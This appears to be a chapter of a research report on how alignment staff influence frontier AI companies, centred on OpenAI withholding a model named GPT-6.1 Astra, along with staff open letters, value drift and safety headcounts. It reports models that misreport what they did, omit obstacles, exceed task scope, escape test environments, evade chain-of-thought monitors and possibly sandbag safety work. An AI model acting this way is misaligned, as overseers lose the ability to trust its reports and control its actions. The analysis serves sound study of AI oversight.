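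OpenAI calls the most capable model in each generation Astra. It also sells cheaper models, such as Sol for everyday work and Terra for bulk tasks. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only on 3 September, so by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was giving up a quick upgrade to a new product.

### What the tests found

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short in tests of whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and at times did not accurately report what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside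 tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not say which, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The previous model's tests suggest what they might have been. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one group of tests on obeying restrictions and another on deceiving users. One test offers a bait target to a model struggling with a hard hacking problem. Another gives the model a broken search tool, presumably to see whether it reports that the search failed. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to forecast how the model would behave in ordinary use.

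Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Customers would have liked that, but a more persistent model is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI wanted both persistence and restraint, and it chose not to sell the model when it couldn't have both by October. That decision is more informative than a review in which everyone already wanted the same thing.

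### Who could overrule whom

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, relies on the Safety Advisory Group, set up in December 2023. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group of its own staff. The chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The framework did not name the other members. A spokesperson said that Agarwal's work included deciding which safeguards were necessary, and that leadership of the group rotated in one-year terms. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, someone else took over in early 2026.

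The group only advises OpenAI's executives, so Sam Altman could have released GPT-6.1 Astra against its advice. The board or Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee could then have stopped him. The reports don't say that either happened, or that the group handled the case at all. If Altman agreed to withhold the model as soon as he saw the results, these formal powers may have mattered very little.

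The framework's thresholds also address a different question, which is how dangerous a model's abilities are. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach Critical, the highest level for hacking, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI's rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical on 1 September, but OpenAI began releasing it two days later.

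GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld because of its behaviour. The closest known rule for such a case dates from 2025, when OpenAI promised, after an update to GPT-4o had flattered users, that problems such as deception could block a launch. If Jain's staff relied on that promise, the testers OpenAI overruled in 2025 deserve some of the credit for the decision to withhold Astra.

### The pauses before it

Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in which its models got out of their test environments or reached other organisations' systems without permission. In July it also reported that it had earlier paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, and in August it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

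The largest pause came just before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached the internet although it was supposed to work offline. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. Mint reports that the model in this incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

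This pause makes the shelving slightly weaker evidence of the testers' influence. A developer whose model fails a test would normally train it further and test it again. If the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, which seems likely, OpenAI could not quickly repair the model before October. In that case, its executives had to choose between releasing a model that had failed and releasing nothing, because a two-week delay would not have been enough to fix it. They still chose the cautious option, but this does not show that they would have given up the launch as readily if they could have repaired the model.

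### Seven weeks later

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired version of the shelved model or a separately developed one.

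The delay appears to have done some good. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that tested it as an agent. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two alignment evaluations, so OpenAI had probably fixed or avoided part of the problem. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment around training and testing.

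According to the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The new model's fault may have been much milder, but outsiders can't check that without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores. Or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept such a fault between September and November. By then it had more reason to be impatient, because it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares.

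GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more capable model mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the problem harder. His point about misleading tests is hard to dismiss, and METR had raised much the same worry about Anthropic's alignment tests.

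The shelving bears on *r*, which stands for the risk that a changed decision removes in the sum that sets out the argument for influence. It delayed an upgrade by a few weeks, after which OpenAI released its first public model to reach "High", the level below Critical, for the ability to improve AI systems. The delay may also have done nothing to reduce risk inside the company. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe wherever they are but sets "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks a misaligned model is more dangerous inside a company than outside it. If he is right, the risk removed depends a good deal on whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, which the reports on the shelving don't mention.

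### Other reasons to withhold the model

The summer's incidents don't by themselves explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. If they did, OpenAI should have held back all its powerful models for a while, whatever the tests found. Instead, it released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the worst of the incidents, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates as Critical for hacking. Nor was GPT-6.1 Astra the model that had just embarrassed the company. The incidents probably did make OpenAI more willing to act on a bad test result, and nothing on record contradicts this.

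Official inquiries could have had a similar effect. Senator Josh Hawley had opened one into OpenAI earlier in September, according to Axios. Two days after OpenAI shelved Astra, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had already been going on for weeks. Hawley's inquiry was about a break-in by OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had mainly feared him, it would have been most careful about models that are good at hacking, but it released another such model within a month.

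The inquiries do more to explain why OpenAI made the decision public. A company can drop an unreleased model without telling anyone, but OpenAI's head of safety systems discussed this one with a national newspaper the day before the company's annual developer conference. Somebody who suspects safetywashing could fairly point out that OpenAI looked careful at a useful moment and lost only a few weeks of sales. But OpenAI also revealed to investigators that it had just built a model more deceptive than its last one, which a public relations department acting alone would probably have preferred to keep quiet.

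Concern about liability fits the facts better. An agent that exceeds its instructions may damage a customer's systems, and if it then misreports what it did, the customer has more reason to sue. A company worried about this would care about the two faults Jain named, and would hold a model to a stricter standard for customers' use than for its own staff's. But it might also have offered the model to a few large customers whose contracts made them bear the risk. OpenAI knew how to do this, because it had first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Its decision to shelve the successor altogether is slight evidence that lawsuits weren't its only concern.

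Ordinary concern for product quality would produce the same pattern, and it is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Customers don't want to pay for an assistant that claims to have finished work it hasn't done. Neel Nanda advises safety researchers at DeepMind to look for problems like this one, where what they want is also good for business. If the head of sales would have objected to GPT-6.1 Astra after using it for a week, the alignment tests only led OpenAI to the same decision sooner. The evidence against this explanation is that the model was more persistent than its predecessor, and that OpenAI's record with GPT-4o suggests executives will release a model with a troubling personality when it does well on other measures.

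OpenAI also had other models to sell. By late October its customers could buy GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $10 per million output tokens, judging by Help Net Security's price comparison. GPT-6.1 Terra cost half as much, and OpenAI said it matched GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Having these models explains why OpenAI could afford to withhold its best one, but not why it chose to, since it could have sold all three. It also suggests that the executives would have been much harder to persuade if GPT-6.1 Astra had been their only new product, or if a competitor had just pulled far ahead. The preparedness team's fallback plan for GPT-4o likewise relied on having another model ready to launch.

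Some of these explanations are compatible with influence, so it is a mistake to divide a fixed amount of credit among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had an 80% chance of shelving the model given both the failed alignment tests and the summer's incidents, a 30% chance given the failed tests without the incidents, and a 5% chance given the incidents without any alignment tests. Removing the tests would then lower the chance by 75 points, and removing the incidents would lower it by 50. The two effects add up to more than 80 points because most of each cause's effect depended on the other. Showing that the incidents mattered therefore doesn't show that the testers had no influence.

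The record supports one of these numbers fairly well. OpenAI had been willing to sell GPT-6 Astra, and it would have had little reason to treat GPT-6.1 Astra differently without some way of finding out that the newer model was more deceptive.

### The people who built the tests

Someone at OpenAI had to decide that scope and honesty were worth measuring, design tasks to test them, and make the results reliable enough for an executive to act on. This work is a less visible form of influence than arguing over a launch, and it happens months earlier. The people who tested GPT-4o in April 2025 could say only that the model felt slightly off, whereas Jain could point to two evaluations on which an earlier model had done better.

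OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes one such test. After the July break-in, staff built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it was supposed to do. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI advertised it as the most aligned model in the world.

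That claim may have helped the testers three weeks later. A company that has told its customers a model never exceeds its authority on some test will find it awkward to sell them a successor that sometimes does. It is not public whether this test was one of the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse. Staff might gain influence over a launch they will oppose by supplying a favorable statistic for one they support.

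It is less clear how much of this depended on alignment staff. After a break-in that made news around the world, OpenAI would surely have tested for the same behaviour even without staff who worried about extinction. Having people who knew how to build such a test is probably why it was ready within two months. Alignment staff are more likely to have made a difference to the tests for deception, since the summer's incidents were mainly about models getting into systems they shouldn't, and researchers who fear misaligned AI had worried about deception long before then.

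The tests also have a serious limit, which is that they only catch a model that misbehaves where its developers can see it, as GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's new evaluation, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. According to Transformer, a newsletter about AI, OpenAI conceded in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the company would probably not notice if the model secretly did badly on purpose. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was doing this on safety work it disliked. OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when told to try, though it said GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

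OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite these doubts, but that same month it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it had measured. An alignment team can apparently stop a launch when it has measured a fault, but is much less likely to succeed with only a well-founded suspicion. A model that deceived people more skilfully than GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed the tests, and fear of such a model motivates most alignment work.

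The September card listed two tests for deceiving users, one about coding and one using the broken search tool. By November OpenAI had added another, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "Blocker Deception". It apparently measures whether a model admits what hindered its work. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on this test than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the result the day it released the model.

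## The staff letters of 2023 and 2026

Only a few people had a say in whether OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra. But a frontier AI company also depends on hundreds or thousands of employees who take no part in such decisions and who could stop its work by leaving. If alignment researchers change these colleagues' minds, the effect should show when staff act together. The largest examples of such collective action are two open letters, from November 2023 and July 2026.

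### The letter that brought Altman back

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later employees sent the board a letter calling on the directors to reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman and then resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Within two days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

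The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff is the clearest example of employees changing what a frontier AI company does. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board, but they could not have emptied the company in a week, as the staff could by resigning.

Nearly all employees had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Staff had other reasons too. Many liked Altman, the board never gave them a specific explanation for dismissing him, and anyone who refused to sign soon stood out.

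Alignment staff shared all these reasons. Ilya Sutskever signed the letter, although he had voted for the dismissal. Lilian Weng, who led safety work on the models OpenAI was selling, also signed. Jan Leike publicly called on the board to resign. There is no public breakdown of the signatures by team.

Somebody worried about existential risk could have signed the 2023 letter in good conscience. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same models without a nonprofit board above them, and OpenAI's promise of computing power for Superalignment would have been worthless. But the letter also helped remove directors who had the formal power to stop a release. When Leike resigned six months later because he could not get what his alignment team needed, his colleagues did not threaten to leave en masse, though the letter had shown that such a threat could force the company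 to change course.

### What the 2026 signatories asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

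The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their own employers. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, guessed that they wanted people to design a treaty that both the United States and China would want to sign, talk to China about it, and invent ways to check that neither country was cheating. For example, inspectors might need to detect a training run above an agreed size.

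akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 62 from Meta. Simon Willison later saw a total of 1,324. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a comparison by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

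| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. The Google signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is somewhat lower. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

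The totals alone don't show that concern had spread beyond safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo had estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI once worked on AGI safety, which would have been about 4% of the company in late 2023. If that share had stayed the same as OpenAI grew, there would have been about 400 such people by 2026, more than the number who signed. The signatories' job titles are better evidence of a spread. At OpenAI they included several people who work on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, and others who work on reasoning and reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, also signed. Signatories at Anthropic included the head of Claude Code and a recruiter.

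### The alignment teams' part in it

Many of the best-known people in company alignment work signed the letter, including Leike, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Bowman at Anthropic; Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and Anca Dragan at Google; and Saachi Jain at OpenAI. But none of them needed persuading, and nobody has said publicly that an alignment team wrote the letter or collected the signatures.

Astral Codex Ten mainly credits two outside organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, for the campaign. Steven Adler of Guidelight used to do safety research at OpenAI, so a former insider had some part in it. Before publication, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic circulated the petition and shared it with colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*. Those employees may well have been alignment researchers, but their names are not public.

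Company leaders were involved in the letter too. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the whole letter and had used safety organisations to make it look spontaneous, partly to avoid trouble with competition law. Astral Codex Ten gave this theory about a 30% chance. Dario Amodei's name appeared only after the letter was public. He may have been trying not to pressure his staff, or the organisers may have kept him out until then. But four of his co-founders were already near the top of the list, so a junior employee at Anthropic could hardly have thought that signing was risky.

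None of the signatories whom Mowshowitz quotes says that alignment colleagues or a conversation at work led them to sign. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of testing what models can do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder. Another OpenAI employee said recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources.

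This matches DeepMind's old surveys of its researchers, though conversations with alignment staff may still have prepared people for what they saw. Anthropic gives alignment research the most prominence and had the highest share of signatories, which fits that idea but fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that worried people choose to work there. DeepMind has had a safety team for many years, yet only about one in 50 of its employees signed.

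### What the companies did afterwards

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter almost immediately. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the same need. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that progress might "at some point in the future" be so fast that the world would have to pace it. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment.

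The endorsements probably changed very little, because the leaders had already said similar things. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Two weeks before the letter, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body to test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In an interview published the same day as the letter, Altman said that the world might have to pace AI development and that OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in.

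John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further than the letter. In his comment on it, he hoped that the companies would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Five weeks later, they don't seem to have done so. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra the same week. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training in August, but they attributed those pauses to their models' behaviour, not to the letter.

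The letter was addressed to the government, so it would be unfair to judge it only by what the companies did. Schulman thought it created common knowledge, meaning that the many worried employees each now knew that the others were worried and that the others knew it too. This could help an alignment team, because an engineer who wants to delay a training run can now point to a public statement signed by the company's chief scientist. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter similarly showed staff that their executives approved of supporting a slowdown.

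Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that governments would agree on a careful plan. According to Astral Codex Ten, this implied that humanity's chance of survival had risen by a few percentage points. That gain would be far larger than anything an alignment team could achieve by improving one company's releases, because an agreement would cover every company. But Kokotajlo called his numbers guesses, and they also reflected other events from the previous two months. If the estimate is roughly right, the credit belongs to the organisers and the more than a thousand signatories, only some of whom were alignment researchers.

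The 2023 letter had a much greater effect on the company it concerned. Over 90% of OpenAI's staff made a specific demand of their board and threatened to leave, and the board gave in within days. In 2026 about 3% asked somebody else to start preparing for something that might become necessary. An alignment team that wanted to use staff pressure to stop a dangerous release would need a letter much more like the first. It would have to persuade most of its colleagues to risk their jobs and shares, whereas in 2023 the shares were a reason to sign.

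### How a workplace changes its staff

Companies also influence their alignment teams. This can cause value drift, a gradual change in a person's views that comes from their surroundings and incentives rather than from arguments they would endorse. In its 2023 career guide, 80,000 Hours reported that some experts advise people to assume their workplace affects them psychologically. An employee might come to think safety matters much less simply because the people around them think so. 80,000 Hours found this less worrying as the companies became more concerned about risk, but still thought applicants should take it into account.

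Holly Elmore argues that one worried person who joins a company of 1,000, with investors to satisfy and competitors to beat, will not influence it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way." But in 2016 she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when it was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT succeeded, because the companies then had a valuable product and a clear way to improve it.

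One reader of her post pointed out that almost everybody thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everybody. A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters for a small team. Suppose that 40 alignment researchers in a company of 1,000 rate their worry about AI at 9 out of 10 and everyone else rates theirs at 3, so the average is 3.24. If each person moves a tenth of the way towards the average, the researchers fall to about 8.4 and their colleagues rise to about 3.02. The total worry in the company has not changed, but each researcher has moved 24 times as far as each colleague.

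Real alignment teams have some protection against this because their members talk mostly to one another, and because someone with a good argument can change many minds without changing their own. The model still makes Elmore's conclusion easier to understand, because it doesn't depend on anyone being weak or greedy.

Shares add a different kind of pressure. A researcher who expects to become rich if the company succeeds may examine the arguments for quitting a little more sceptically than the arguments for staying, even without lying about the risks. Elmore likewise warns ordinary investors against buying into AI companies because doing so ties their own success to the companies'. Status works similarly, since people on a famous company's alignment team receive invitations and respect that they might lose by leaving. Most of their friends may work there too.

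To reduce these pressures, 80,000 Hours recommends keeping up with safety researchers outside the company and having enough savings to live on for six to 12 months. It also advises people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure to work somewhere else. The reader who replied to Elmore suggested living on much less than the salary and announcing in advance what the company would have to do to make one quit. The announcement seems the most useful of these precautions, because friends can hold an employee to it after the employee's standards have changed, but few employees seem to have made one.

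### Whether a changed mind is a corrupted one

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Elmore had at least overstated her case. He had not found that people who joined frontier AI companies were inevitably corrupted, and he argued that working there gives people deeper expertise, which makes them better informed about important questions. On this view, someone who joins expecting disaster and becomes calmer may have learned that a particular danger is easier to handle than it looked from outside.

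These cases are hard to tell apart, even for the person concerned. Someone who has learned something can usually name the result that changed their mind, and would have become more worried if it had gone the other way. If they have drifted, they may notice only that the old worry no longer feels urgent. But clever people are good at finding reasons afterwards, so being able to give one is only weak evidence that they learned something.

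People's views after they leave may be more revealing. If their old views return within a few months without new evidence, their surroundings at the company probably caused the earlier change. Jacob Hilton later rejected many of his 2022 opinions about OpenAI, but he isn't a clear example because he also had several more years of evidence about the company. New colleagues and a motive to believe that leaving was right may also influence former employees' views.

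Drift can also make people more worried. A newcomer at Anthropic whose colleagues expect superintelligence soon might come to expect it too without examining the arguments. Some of Anthropic's 546 signatures may reflect this. Anyone who attributes a calm OpenAI researcher's views to their workplace should be willing to do the same for an anxious Anthropic researcher.

Nobody seems to have published a survey that tracks employees' views from the time they join a frontier AI company. DeepMind's surveys asked what had changed people's minds, and the 2026 letter records what some people were willing to sign on one occasion. A better study would ask recruits on their first day, and every year afterward, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what would make them resign. The researchers would have to keep surveying people who left, or the results would mostly describe those who were comfortable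 enough to stay. They could also survey people who turned down job offers from the same companies. If both groups became less worried at the same rate, the workplace would probably not be the cause.

### Speaking in public

Elmore thinks the worst effect of these jobs is that they keep people quiet. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and people outside hold back because they hope to be hired or don't want to upset friends who work there. She would rather they built public pressure for regulation. She expects that if all the safety-minded staff quit, almost nothing would change inside the companies, but the movement outside would be clearer and stronger. Cotton-Barratt replied that working at a company can give people a better platform. He thought DeepMind's paper on AGI safety would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had written it.

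Safety researchers disagree about how to use that platform. Some think that anyone who believes the race should stop ought to say so whenever they discuss their research in public. Otherwise, they argue, listeners hear only about promising techniques and conclude that the experts have the risks under control. They also say that officials are struck by how rarely company staff ask them to stop the whole industry, and that a researcher whose employer forbids such remarks gives that employer undeserved credibility.

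Others reply that most safety researchers have no public profile, and that their colleagues take more notice of what they write on internal message boards. A researcher who ignores the communications department will probably lose permission to give interviews before losing the job. The greater risk is that executives will start to see the whole safety team as troublemakers and stop listening to its advice, which matters for a team that relies on persuasion. The hope of internal influence therefore gives researchers a reason to keep quiet, even if they never gain any.

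Fear, as well as formal rules, can keep staff from speaking publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in another open letter, reported by The Hill, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. They asked the companies to allow criticism about risk, and six of them withheld their names. A researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even when they hardly minded whether they stayed.

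By 2026 much of this fear seems to have gone, at least when employers like the statement. But 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The wording was also mild. Nate Soares, who heads the research institute MIRI, complained that the signatories had opened by saying AI could create a dramatically better future, when experts disagree about whether it is somewhat or extremely likely to destroy civilisation. He wrote that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would not begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

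The Decoder noted that the letter's mild wording let people with very different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the companies were in a deadly race and that people must slow it down to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but said she was not in favour of stopping. In an earlier disagreement, a company safety researcher had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees publicly asked governments to shut down every company, including their own. The letter doesn't settle that disagreement, because the more than 1,100 people who signed it were asking for something weaker. About three-quarters of them worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the letter. Only a statement that the companies opposed would show how many employees would speak up when they might suffer for it.

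## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below shows how the cases relate to the four mechanisms. Its fourth column shows how strong the evidence is that staff changed what a company did, which is a stricter standard than evidence that the event happened.

| Mechanism | Case | What happened | Evidence of influence | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | OpenAI to 2022 | Some capabilities staff came to care about existential risk after joining | Weak | They had watched language models improve |
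| Informal contact | Google DeepMind | Nearly all surveyed researchers said AI progress had changed their minds | Moderate, against influence | Colleagues may have prepared them for what they saw |
| Informal contact | Staff letters | OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023; 1,134 people asked for help in pacing AI in 2026 | Very weak for alignment teams | Share sales in 2023; the summer's incidents and company approval in 2026 |
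| Workshops | All | No known workshop changed how a team worked | None | Companies rarely publish such results |
| Consultation | Google DeepMind | The security team paid for engineers to monitor and restrict AI agents | Moderate | Google wants secure systems anyway |
| Consultation | GPT-4 | OpenAI spent months on testing, while Microsoft put the model into Bing early | Weak | Turning a model into a product takes time |
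| Consultation | GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers won a fallback plan but had one week for tests | Moderate, for a small effect | Everybody expected the model to pass |
| Consultation | GPT-4o, 2025 | Executives overruled testers, then changed the rules | Strong, for failure at the launch | Users' complaints forced the later changes |
| Consultation | Anthropic | Leaders kept a model from most staff for 24 hours | Moderate | Leaders already shared the worry |
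| Consultation | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI withheld a model that did badly in alignment tests | Fairly strong | Customers don't want a deceptive assistant |
| Transfer | Superalignment | Four researchers and two co-founders moved towards alignment, and half soon left OpenAI | Moderate, for a small effect | The co-founders had their own interest in the subject |
| Transfer | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work for a time | Weak for alignment teams | Anthropic had valuable models to protect from theft |

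The evidence is strongest for consultation, partly because it leaves documents and dates. A conversation over lunch could have prevented something worse than GPT-6.1 Astra and left no record. Still, the consultation cases turned out very differently, and a few conditions might explain why.

### Power to block

Formal authority explains little about why the outcomes differed. In April 2025 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already delay a release, yet the executives launched the flattering version of GPT-4o over the doubts of testers who had only an impression that something was wrong. In September 2026 the executives withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when its testers could show them a measured fault, and nobody has reported that the committee had to force them.

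The committee's power may have influenced decisions without being used, since an executive who expects the board to refuse has little reason to argue. But people can also lose formal power by using it. Most of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal", and that employees with the same focus were becoming marginalised.

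Written rules have a similar weakness. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safety level above ASL-3, including the warning signs to test for, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By then the policy named some dangerous abilities for the next level but left out the detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. An employee who had planned to cite the promise would have had to argue for it again.

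Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed a position that has no veto but is harder to ignore. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, which he first published in 2023, draws its argument from corporate governance in other industries and contains no new data. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works, and they report to the board instead of to senior managers. In Schuett's scheme, the staff who run a product manage its risks, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and the auditors check both groups.

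Anthropic's Stress-Testing team belongs with the specialists, because it examines the argument that a model is safe. An auditor would also check that the safeguards the argument relies on were switched on, and might have noticed much sooner that contractors' conversations had no filters against bioweapons. Schuett thinks auditors could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. He accepts that auditors would slow work down, that senior managers could capture them, and that they would need to be able to recognise bad practice. The last requirement is hard to meet in AI safety, because good practice changes every few months.

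### How many people work on safety

Larger teams might have more influence, but nobody can say with much confidence how large these teams are. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, testified that about 200 people there work on safety. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups he described, which cover guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the written rules for how models should behave, and investigations. Kolter added that other teams were now doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

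Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports that 373 people were working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, at most 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The companies had refused to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the full column, also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai deliberately counted broadly, including temporary fellows, people who hunt for bugs for rewards, and staff who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said its count of 119 left out many people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI.

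A narrower definition gives a far smaller number. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the equivalent of 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Kolter's figure for OpenAI is 13 times as large, although the two counts are only about a year apart. The film *The AI Doc* gives an estimate, repeated in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, of fewer than 200 people worldwide who focus specifically on AI safety. These figures could all be right if they count different kinds of work. For example, stopping ChatGPT from giving medical advice to a child is safety work in Kolter's sense, but it does nothing about a model that hides its aims.

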